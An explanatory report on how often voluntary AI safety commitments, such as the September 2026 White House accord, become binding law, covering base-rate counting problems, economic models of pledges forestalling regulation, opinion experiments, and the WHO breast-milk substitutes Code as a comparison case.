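# How often voluntary AI safety commitments become binding law, and what forecasters have learned from such transitions

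## What counts as a move from pledge to law, and how a base rate is counted

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by companies that no law requires them to make or keep. Governments often accept pledges while they decide whether to legislate. AI companies have made safety pledges since 2023, when a first group gave commitments to the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on how the companies would police themselves. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it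 is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes. Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

When companies have made a promise, forecasters try to estimate how likely a law is by a given date. To do this, they have to define what would count as a law, then find out how often such laws have followed similar promises. There is no agreed figure for how often this happens, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

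### From promise to enforced duty

A binding rule is a legal duty, created by or under a statute, that can be enforced through a penalty or other means. Several steps separate a pledge from an enforced duty. Companies make the pledge; a legislator introduces a bill; the legislature enacts it; its duties enter into force, sometimes much later; and an authority first enforces them with an order, fine or lawsuit. Many bills stop early. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

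The gap after enactment is easier to overlook. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed such a text on July 1, 2027, the time lag from the September 2026 accord would be nine months to enactment and 27 months to when the main duties take effect, with the first penalty later still. Forecasters can therefore learn very little from a time lag without a stated end point.

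For a forecaster, codification means that a legislature enacts as a duty all or part of what companies had earlier pledged. Lawyers also use the word for gathering all the leading rules of a field into one comprehensive statute. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, cites a definition of this kind and observes that few industry codes come close to meeting it.

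Terry also describes a spectrum that Australian officials use. It starts with self-regulation, where the industry alone enforces its rules. Quasi-regulation adds government pressure without formal law. Under co-regulation, the industry writes and runs the rules, and legislation makes them enforceable. The last category is explicit government regulation. A pledge can move along this spectrum without a legislature voting on it. The 2026 accord has arguably moved beyond self-regulation already, though it is still not a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to hire outside safety auditors.

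### Statutes and their substitutes

Three other instruments can put duties on companies, and headline writers tend to call all of them "rules". An agency rule is the closest to a statute. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how a US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and then issues a final rule that can have the force of law. The agency can do this only with power delegated by Congress, which can take that power back or overturn the rule. A court can also vacate the rule.

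An executive order comes from the president alone. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only when it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. Congress can also write an order's content into a statute. Someone forecasting codification would count that later vote as the event, rather than the signing of the order.

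Contract conditions bind only those who sign the contract, so a federal purchasing clause on AI would not bind a developer with no government business. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, released a draft of such a clause. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA did this outside ordinary rulemaking. It could do so because contract matters are exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure. The revised draft, released in June, would place substantial obligations on contractors that process government data through large language models, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

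Only a statute is strictly an act of the legislature. An agency rule is binding, so it belongs in a count of binding rules, but it does not show that a legislature chose to codify a pledge. It may rest on authority that Congress delegated decades earlier for another purpose. Voluntary standards can even gain legal weight without a new instrument. Fryc notes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that US courts already look to industry standards when they decide what counts as reasonable care. These substitutes for a statute still matter, but a forecasting question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends in yes or no, have to name the instrument that counts.

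### The vocabulary of a forecast

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to count. The base rate is the share of that class in which the event happened within a stated time. If a forecaster collects 40 pledges and 6 of them became law within five years, the base rate is 15%. The usual advice is to start with the base rate and then turn to the details of the case. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) illustrates this with guessing whether a particular family has a pet, which starts from the roughly 62% of American households that do.

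To calculate a base rate, a forecaster must first choose which class of past cases to count. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, by Beck, cites the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who observed that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes. Venn advised choosing the most specific class that still has enough cases to use. Beck gives the example of a forecaster early in the pandemic, who could have started from a base rate of about 20%, because annual US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the last 73 years, or from zero, because it had not done so in the last 30. Inflation then surged. Beck also warns that base rates differ in kind. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, the chance of a test next year would not be 5% in the same sense, because a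 test is a political decision. Passing a law is also a political decision, so the base rate of codification is a starting point for a forecast and shouldn't be treated as the true probability.

The window is the period within which the event must happen to count. If 3 of 20 pledges become law within two years and 8 within ten, the base rate is 15% for a two-year window and 40% for a ten-year one. In mid-September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance for Congress to act on AI before the November midterm elections was almost gone. That lowers the probability of a law much more for a window ending in November than for one ending in 2028. The start of the window matters too. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, an event that happened before a question's launch normally does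 not count, so a law signed the day before the launch would not produce a yes.

A case is censored if it is still open when counting stops. For example, if a pledge made in January 2025 has a five-year window to become law, and no law has passed when counting stops at the end of 2026, two years of the window have been observed and three have not. Counting the pledge as a failure assumes that no law will pass in those three years. Excluding it discards the two observed years, which can help estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year that a law passes given that none has passed yet.

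Calibration and the Brier score measure the quality of forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of 50 bills is well calibrated if about 10 of them pass. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Good Judgment Open reports 0.18 for the same forecast because it adds the squared gap for "no" to the one for "yes". Its scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so scores from different sites can be compared only after checking how each site calculates them.

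### Ten invented pledges

Suppose companies in an imaginary federal country have made ten pledges to the national government, and a researcher counts how many became law within five years of being made.

| Pledge | Years since it was made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | National statute enacting all of it, after 4 years |
| B | 3 | National statute enacting all of it, after 2 years |
| C | 8 | National statute enacting part of it, after 3 years |
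| D | 7 | National statute enacting part of it, after 4 years |
| E | 6 | One state's statute enacting all of it, after 2 years |
| F | 10 | No law |
| G | 8 | No law |
| H | 6 | No law |
| I | 2 | No law yet |
| J | 1 | No law yet |

Under the strictest definition, a pledge becomes law only if a national statute enacts all of it. The researcher counts A and B, two of the ten pledges, and gets 20%. The other rows in the next table use the same ten pledges.

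| Counting rule | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| National statute, whole pledge | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Partial codification also counts | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| State statutes count, partial codification does not | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Partial codification and state statutes both count | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Strict rule, open cases I and J dropped | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Strict rule, every pledge under five years old dropped | 1 of 7 | 14% |
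| Cases found by starting from national statutes | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Partial codification doubles the rate, and it is where real cases are hardest to sort. Fryc shows how differently US states have treated the same voluntary standards for AI, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. California requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate such standards. Texas gives a legal defense to those that comply. The Californian duty to disclose is a binding rule, though a thinner one than a duty to follow the standard. The Texan defense obliges nobody to do anything, and a strict counter would leave it out. (These are standards that outside bodies wrote, and not companies' own promises, but the sorting problem is the same.)

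Counting state laws also raises the rate, because many legislatures could pass one. If each of the 50 states independently had a 2% chance of enacting a given pledge, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In practice states copy one another, so their chances aren't independent, but a pledge is still much more likely to become law in at least one state than in Congress. A state law has a narrower reach than a federal one, though, and a federal law may later override it (preemption).

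Dropping pledges I and J because their outcomes are still unknown biases the rate upward. Pledge B is only three years old and stays in because it has already become law. Had it not, the researcher would have dropped it too, so pledges less than five years old are counted only as successes. A cleaner rule is to exclude every pledge that has not had its full five years, even if it has already become law. This removes B as well, and the rate falls to 14%, below the original figure. The remaining sample is smaller and contains no recent pledges.

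A forecaster who takes a base rate counted under one rule and applies it to a question resolved under another will lose accuracy. The most generous count, which includes partial and state laws and drops the open cases, gives 5 of 8, or 62.5%. If a forecaster applies that rate to ten new questions that resolve yes only on a national statute enacting the whole pledge, and two of them resolve yes, the Brier score is 0.34. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16.

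### Starting from the laws

The last line of the table is the most misleading. A researcher who lists the national statutes and looks back for earlier pledges finds A, B, C and D, and may conclude that pledges reliably become law. The search misses F, G and H because no national statute followed them. Adding the statutes that had no pledge would not fix this. If the country had 16 statutes on these industries and 4 followed a pledge, the researcher would learn that 25% of the laws followed a pledge, but still would not know what share of pledges were followed by a law.

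Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, or selection by outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows the problem using a then common claim that repressing labor helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based the claim on a few fast growers, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, more repression went with faster growth and accounted statistically for 56% of the variation. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for only 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Many stagnant countries had repressed labor just as hard. Geddes did not take this as disproof, since a test with only two variables could hide a real effect, but it showed that the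 fast growers alone could not support the claim.

The East Asian result also shows that a sample can be biased toward successes without anyone intending it. Researchers picked the countries by region, and growth in that region happened to be high. Someone who collects pledges only from industries already under heavy political pressure makes the same mistake.

Lapsed pledges are easy to miss because, unlike statutes, most are not recorded in official registers. Even a researcher who searches thoroughly must decide what to count. Terry cites a 1997 Australian government report that found more than 30,000 codes, standards and specifications, both voluntary and mandatory, across all levels of government. A base rate built on a few dozen well-known pledges omits nearly everything of this kind, and how well known a pledge is probably relates to whether a law followed.

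### Which came first

If Congress passes a law in 2027 that obliges AI developers to hire outside auditors, it would be entered in a table like the one above as a pledge that became law, because the accord of September 2026 promised such audits. But lawmakers were considering related requirements before the accord. A House bill to make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities appeared on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two weeks before the accord, senators were already discussing a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Saxena described a measure with an outside-audit requirement twelve days before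 the companies promised audits.

The pledge may have led to the law, but the order alone cannot show that the legislature was codifying a promise. The bills may have led to the pledge, because companies that expect a legal duty have reason to promise it first, either to shape the law or to delay it or make it less likely. Public worry about AI may also have produced both the pledge and the law.

A forecaster can use a pattern without knowing its cause, as long as the new case resembles the old ones, but anyone asking whether obtaining a pledge makes a law more likely has to know the cause. Recording the date of the first bill helps the forecaster too. Suppose that in the invented country bills were already pending when companies made pledges A, C, D and F. Counting partial codification, three of those four became national law, compared with one of the other six. A pending bill would then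 be far more useful for forecasting than the pledge. A statute that repeats a pledge's own definitions and thresholds, when earlier bills had used different ones, is better evidence of codification than any order of dates.

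## Theory and experiments on whether a pledge speeds or delays law

A pledge can forestall a law, making it less likely or later. But a pledge that works might also bring a law forward by giving legislators something tested to copy. Economists have modeled forestalling since the 1990s, mostly for pollution. The argument that pledges are a step toward law comes largely from people who have worked on AI policy. Experiments have tested one part of the process, how a pledge affects people's support for a law.

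### A pledge large enough to stop a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model a contest between firms and consumers who want less pollution. The firms first choose how far to cut their emissions voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to enter politics, which is costly because they have to organize. If they enter, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. If they stay out, the government sets no standard and the firms make only the voluntary cuts.

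The model resembles theories of how an established company keeps a competitor out of its market, usually by investing in ways that would hurt the competitor after entry. The firms in this model instead cut more than they otherwise would. This leaves consumers better off even if they lobby, so they have less to gain from lobbying.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI safety law would impose ten units of strictness. Each unit is worth $5 million to the advocacy groups that want the law and costs the companies $6 million. A campaign costs the groups $15 million and has a 50% chance of producing the law. With no pledge, the groups expect to gain $25 million (0.5 × 10 × $5 million), which is $10 million more than the campaign costs, so they campaign. The companies then expect to lose $30 million (0.5 × 10 × $6 million).

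If the companies first pledge p units, and keep the pledge whatever happens, the law would add only 10 − p units. The campaign is then worth 0.5 × 5 × (10 − p) − 15 to the groups, in millions of dollars, which falls to zero when p is 4. If the pledge is just above four units, the groups don't campaign and no law passes. The pledge costs the companies about $24 million, less than the $30 million they expected to lose. The groups get about $20 million of benefit, compared with a net $10 million from campaigning. Both sides are better off, but expected strictness drops from five units to about four, which matters to anyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign.

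The result depends heavily on how much a campaign costs.

| Cost of a campaign | Pledge needed to stop it | Cost of that pledge | What the companies do | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8 units | $48 million | No pledge | 50% |
| $10 million | 6 units | $36 million | No pledge | 50% |
| $15 million | 4 units | $24 million | Pledge | 0% |
| $20 million | 2 units | $12 million | Pledge | 0% |
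| $25 million or more | None | None | No pledge | 0% |

When campaigning is easy, the companies would have to promise so much that they prefer to risk the law. When it is very hard, nobody threatens them, so they have no reason to promise anything. Companies make pledges only when the difficulty of campaigning is between these extremes. Anyone comparing industries with and without pledges would therefore also be comparing industries whose critics differ in how easily they can organize.

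Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that firms reduced their releases as the threat grew. So firms seem to act voluntarily when they fear a law, but this finding doesn't establish that the cuts kept laws from passing, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

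The example also assumes that the pledge lasts. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but an AI company can withdraw a promise about its future models fairly easily. If the advocacy groups expect the companies to deliver only half of what they promise, a pledge of four units counts as two, and a campaign is worth $5 million again.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

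Segerson and Miceli modeled negotiations between a regulator and polluters in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and studied such agreements again in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The two sides try to agree on a voluntary level of protection, knowing that the legislature may impose one if they fail. An agreement can save money because firms choose their own methods and the government has less to administer.

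Suppose, with the numbers above, that this flexibility lowers the cost of each unit from $6 million to $5 million. The companies still expect to lose $30 million if talks fail, so they will accept up to six units. The regulator expects five units from leaving the matter to the legislature (a 50% chance of ten) and will accept anything above that, so they should settle between five and six. If the chance of a law falls to 20%, the regulator will accept anything above two units, and the companies will offer at most 2.4. The agreement gets weaker as a law becomes less likely, even though the risk it is supposed to reduce hasn't changed.

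When several companies could make a pledge, each would prefer to free-ride on the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that must meet a joint emissions target to avoid a tax. They find that some firms still have a reason to take part. A pledge signed by only part of an industry is therefore consistent with forestalling a law.

Pledges may also affect when a law comes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator over time. In the model, when there is an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to head off public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. Being able to self-regulate saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay reduces the chance of a law proportionally more over a short forecast window. If a pledge halves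 the yearly chance of a law from 20% to 10%, the chance of a law falls from 49% to 27% over three years and from 89% to 65% over ten.

Political scientists call the government's ability to step in with legislation the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert used the idea in a 2008 article to ask whether firms in Europe's paper and plastics industries regulate themselves without a threat of adverse legislation. If this threat produces pledges, they will cluster in industries where a law was already likely, which can completely hide their effect in preventing laws. For example, industries under threat might start with a 60% chance of a law, which a pledge lowers to 40%, while industries under no threat make no pledges and have a 10% chance. A researcher would then find laws four times as often after pledges as without them, even though every pledge had made a law less likely.

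The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers programs in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Lyon argues that these may be weak tools, used when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. In that case, the government adopts a pledge because it lacks the votes for a law, and the pledge is not the reason no law follows. This makes historical cases hard to interpret. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several OECD countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. The campaigns appear to have forestalled the taxes, unless the taxes would have failed anyway.

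### Pledges as prototypes of a law

The strongest case that pledges speed legislation concerns the details of a law. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". If the protections are not in place, the developer delays release or further development. In one example, the capability is advising a malicious novice well enough for them to produce a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then have to make sure that determined users cannot get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are unlikely to steal its weights, the numerical values that make it work.

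Legislators would struggle on their own to write a rule for models that could help novices make weapons. The ideal test would give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, but it is too dangerous to run. Developers can run safer approximations in a laboratory, but these are slow and expensive, so most use simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests that the model is far from dangerous, but a good score is harder to interpret because the model may have memorized similar material. Companies that make a commitment have to choose tests, set thresholds and find out which protections work. Karnofsky calls this "experimenting and prototyping" and expects some early choices to look ill-conceived within a year or two.

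His example timeline, published in September 2024, starts with one to two years in which more institutions publish commitments while companies try them out. Formal industry standards and outside audits then become more important. Once practices are mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could base regulation on those that had proved practical. California, at least, moved faster. Its SB 53, signed a year later, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Developers had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the prototype argument fits the form of the law well. It is much harder to tell whether California would have legislated later without them, or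 passed something stricter.

Karnofsky does not think pledges are enough, because he expects commercial pressure to overwhelm them in the long run. He argues that the government should regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. He has a stake in the subject, since he helped develop these commitments in 2023. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

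Others also argue that voluntary commitments can make later laws more workable. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, considers a voluntary trial crucial before a rule becomes law, because it provides evidence that the rule will not backfire. He contrasts this with environmental reviews under US law, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, adds that an established auditing industry could help a government implement a later law. Gupta cites the precedent of social media platforms, which set up procedures for user complaints before the EU and India required them. But Gupta also thinks that companies adopt some voluntary measures, including a 2024 accord on deceptive election content, hoping to avoid rules they would like less.

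A pledge can also change what a company wants from the legislature. Innes and Sam (2008) note that voluntary pollution cuts may deter environmental groups from lobbying but may also lead to tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. For example, a company might already spend $24 million keeping a pledge of four units while its rival spends nothing. A law requiring four units would cost the company nothing extra and its rival $24 million, while a law requiring ten would cost the company another $36 million. The company therefore has a reason to support the weaker law and oppose the stronger one. Karnofsky's commitments can contain an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a competitor that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. A law that bound everyone would reduce that danger.

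A pledge can forestall a law and serve as a prototype for one at the same time. In the earlier example, a pledge of four units was just enough to stop a campaign costing $15 million. If the pledge also supplies tested language for a bill and lowers the cost of campaigning to $10 million, the advocacy groups gain a net $5 million by campaigning, so they go ahead. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

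### Experiments on support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programs forestall regulation. They studied three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from Audubon, the bird conservation organization) and government officials. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which is hard to achieve because companies can free-ride.

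Malhotra explains in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem and that costly rules are unnecessary. The activists' answers are especially relevant to the economic models because the outcome in those models depends on whether an organized group thinks a campaign is worth its cost.

Later experiments on the public found much less. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and told others nothing about them. Separately, they told participants that the company supported a proposed law on bottle deposits, that it opposed the law, or nothing about its position. The pledges improved people's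 view of the company but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make the company meaningfully better at persuading people for or against the law.

In the other study, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth backed. Everyone also saw arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward opposing it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. Comparing the same people's answers before and after showed a rise of about 5 points.

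Two opposing reactions may explain why the change was so small. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the whole-industry experiment of Malhotra and colleagues and found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. These findings are a fairly serious challenge to the claim that pledges erode public support, but the experiment tested only ordinary members of the public, not activists or officials.

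Other studies have mixed results. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase support for laws requiring those practices, though the effects depended on people's politics. By contrast, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports the effect in its title, based on research around a Swiss national referendum. A referendum is a useful setting because a change in voters' opinions can change the law directly, whereas in most countries public opinion has to act through a legislature.

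### Evidence from surveys on AI

Recent surveys on AI measure what people prefer rather than how a pledge affects them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages whose features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority and safety to innovation. However, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference between the two.

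AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that respondents in the United States preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. AIPI is an advocacy group, and forced choices like these show which option people prefer but not how much they care. Even so, only a much larger effect than Kim and colleagues found would overturn margins of around 40 points.

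Another result from the same poll is closer to what Malhotra and colleagues had in mind. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative, so a milder option can evidently draw people away from a drastic one. But standards differ from a company's pledge, and someone who switches from a ban to standards may still want a law.

A pledge might also lower support for a law by increasing trust in companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the industry more were, in most of its statistical models, less supportive of AI regulation, whether weak or strong. This is a correlation, however, and people who already dislike regulation may be more willing to trust companies. In the Coca-Cola experiment, a better opinion of the company did not lead to less support for the law.

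These findings are weak evidence of what a legislature will do. Most voters will never contact a legislator about AI audits, and a bill with 65% support can still die in committee. Officials can lose donors or allies over a vote, a risk they don't face when answering a survey. Kim and colleagues also note that their studies provide little evidence on whether a pledge gives a company more credibility when it lobbies regulators directly, or leads activists to pressure companies instead of governments. A pledge could forestall law in either of these ways without changing public opinion.

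### Telling the two effects apart

Lobbying records, the text of bills and the fate of a pledge after political pressure drops are better places to look than opinion polls.

| What to observe | If the pledge forestalls a law | If the pledge is a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Signatories cite the pledge as a reason to wait, and advocacy groups scale back | Signatories support a law at the level of the pledge, and companies that stayed out resist it |
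| Strictness of any law that passes | Well above the pledge, because a small improvement would not repay a campaign | Close to the pledge, with the same tests and definitions |
| After the threat fades | Companies weaken or drop the pledge | Companies keep practices that have become cheap or useful, and a bill can still build on them |

A fading threat is informative only if it faded for an outside reason, such as an election. If public concern fell because the pledge reassured people, the drop is itself a sign of forestalling. Forestalling can fail if the threat grows after a pledge. In the invented example, an accident that raised a campaign's chance of success from 50% to 80% would make the campaign worth $9 million even with the four-unit pledge in place. The companies would then have to promise more or face a campaign for the law.

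Public endorsements are the weakest of these signs. The line about codification in the September 2026 accord does not commit the signatories to anything. A company may also support a mild bill because it fears a harsher one, in which case codifying its pledge also forestalls a stricter law. The amendments a company fights are more revealing, especially those that would add penalties or go beyond what it has already promised.

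## Counts of voluntary codes and bills that became law

Researchers have tracked a few voluntary codes to see whether laws followed, though most surveys of such codes don't cover later laws. Counts of bills are much more common, but they omit every pledge that never became a bill.

### The breast-milk substitutes code

In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. The Code and later resolutions restrict how companies sell infant formula, feeding bottles and teats, including by ruling out advertising to the public, gifts to health workers and free supplies to hospitals. Merz (2016), in *Selected abstracts from the Breastfeeding and Feminism International Conference 2016*, notes that 118 countries adopted the Code and only the United States opposed it, on free-trade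 grounds.

The Code is a set of rules that governments recommended to one another, not a pledge by formula companies. Governments also urged each other to act on it through legislation or other suitable measures. A government that voted for the Code had already endorsed such rules, whereas a legislature may have no view on what AI companies promise. Codification was therefore probably more likely here than it is for a company pledge. The Code still provides the most complete panel data available, because WHO and its partners have tracked nearly the same countries for decades, including those that did nothing.

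By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states (75%) had legal measures covering at least part of the Code, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024). Reviewers scored each country's laws out of 100, with points for specific provisions, such as 20 for the range of products covered and 10 for monitoring and enforcement. Thirty-three countries scored 75 or more, which WHO calls "substantially aligned". Another 40 scored between 50 and 75, and 73 scored below 50. The remaining 48, including some that rely on voluntary agreements, had no legal measures.

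After 43 years, 75% of countries have put at least one provision of the Code into law, and 17% have laws that match it closely. Half of the 146 countries with legal measures scored below 50. Papua New Guinea is counted among the 146, although its law covers only bottles and teats.

A third answer comes from asking how many of these laws carry penalties. Of the countries with legal measures, 64% define sanctions for violations, which is about 93 countries, or 48% of all member states. Only 18% lay down how an authority should determine and impose the sanctions. (Some penalties may sit in general consumer or advertising laws that the reviewers did not examine.)

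| Year | Countries with any legal measure | Countries matching the Code closely | What counted as a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 103 | 37 | All of the Code's recommendations |
| 2016 | 135 | 39 | All or most provisions |
| 2020 | 136 | 25 | At least 75 points out of 100 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 | At least 75 points out of 100 |

The 2011 figures come from WHO's *Country Implementation of The Code 2011* (2011), which had 199 countries reporting, and from WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (2016), which also supplies the 2016 row. The 2020 figures come from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Policies Relating to Breastfeeding Promotion, Protection, and Support*. WHO began using the points system in 2020, so the apparent drop of 14 close matches between 2016 and 2020 probably reflects stricter scoring rather than repeals.

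The column for any legal measure is steadier and gives a rough hazard rate. Between 2011 and 2016, 32 of the 91 countries without a measure adopted one, or about 8% a year. From 2016 to 2024, 11 of the remaining 59 did, or about 2.5% a year, which is also the average for the three decades before 2011. Over five years, a country has a 12% chance of adopting a measure at the 2.5% rate and about a 35% chance at the 8% rate. The average rate for adopting a close match since 1981 is only about 0.4% a year, or 2% over five years. A forecaster who knew only that "three quarters of countries made the Code law" would badly overestimate the chance of a law in the first few years.

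Even these figures can change without a new law. Two countries joined the list between the 2022 and 2024 reviews. Timor-Leste had passed its first law on the subject. Singapore had not passed a new one, but was added because reviewers found that its food regulations, as amended in 2019, already included several of the Code's provisions. In the Western Pacific, WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) counts eight substantially aligned countries in February 2026, up from five in 2024, but notes that some countries had identified older laws rather than passed new ones. The region's total also rose from 26 countries to 28, so the two counts cover slightly different groups. WHO's new global edition, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), again covers 194 countries. Scores can also fall, as Ukraine's did after it repealed earlier measures.

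The time lags vary widely. Guinea-Bissau issued a decree in 1982, one year after the Code, and Guatemala passed a law in 1983. The Philippines followed in 1986, India and Nepal in 1992, Kenya in 2012 and Timor-Leste in 2023, 42 years after the Code. Papua New Guinea's act dates from 1977, four years before the Code. WHO and UNICEF list only laws in force or about to take effect, so a country that replaced an early law can look like a late adopter. Every EU member appears under 2013, the year of the current EU regulation.

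Because of that regulation, the 146 countries made fewer than 146 separate decisions. The EU's rules apply to its 27 members and also to Iceland, Norway and Monaco, so one act of the EU legislature accounts for at least 30 entries. Counting it once would lower the rate only slightly, from 75% to 71%. Weighting countries by births makes a much larger difference to the strict rate, raising it from 17% to 44%, because the 33 countries with the closest match have 44% of the world's births.

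Merz tracked the Code's status in 197 countries at nine points between 1986 and 2011, on a scale from 1 (no action) to 9 (law). The average was 4.78, roughly the level of a voluntary policy, and it rose over time. Middle-income countries scored slightly higher than rich ones. The least developed countries had the lowest average, but by 2011 they had the largest share with a legally enforceable code. Forecasters need the share of countries with a law, because an average can hide a split between countries that legislate fully and countries that do nothing.

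WHO and UNICEF have also supported the Code by drafting model laws, running regional workshops and holding a congress in 2023 for delegates from about 130 countries. Manufacturers have worked against it, and in 2016 WHO and UNICEF listed their interference among the obstacles to enforcement, along with a lack of political will. Of 55 countries that supplied information on monitoring that year, 32 had a formal mechanism and six had a dedicated budget. No comparable international staff is working to turn AI companies' pledges into national law.

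### Surveys that stop before the law

The largest collection of voluntary AI programs covers 634 programs but doesn't track what happened to them afterward. Gutierrez and Marchant describe it in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They define soft law as a program that creates substantial expectations that the government cannot directly enforce, including principles, guidelines, private standards and codes of practice. Their team at Arizona State University searched for programs published between 2001 and 2019 and labeled each with up to 107 variables and themes.

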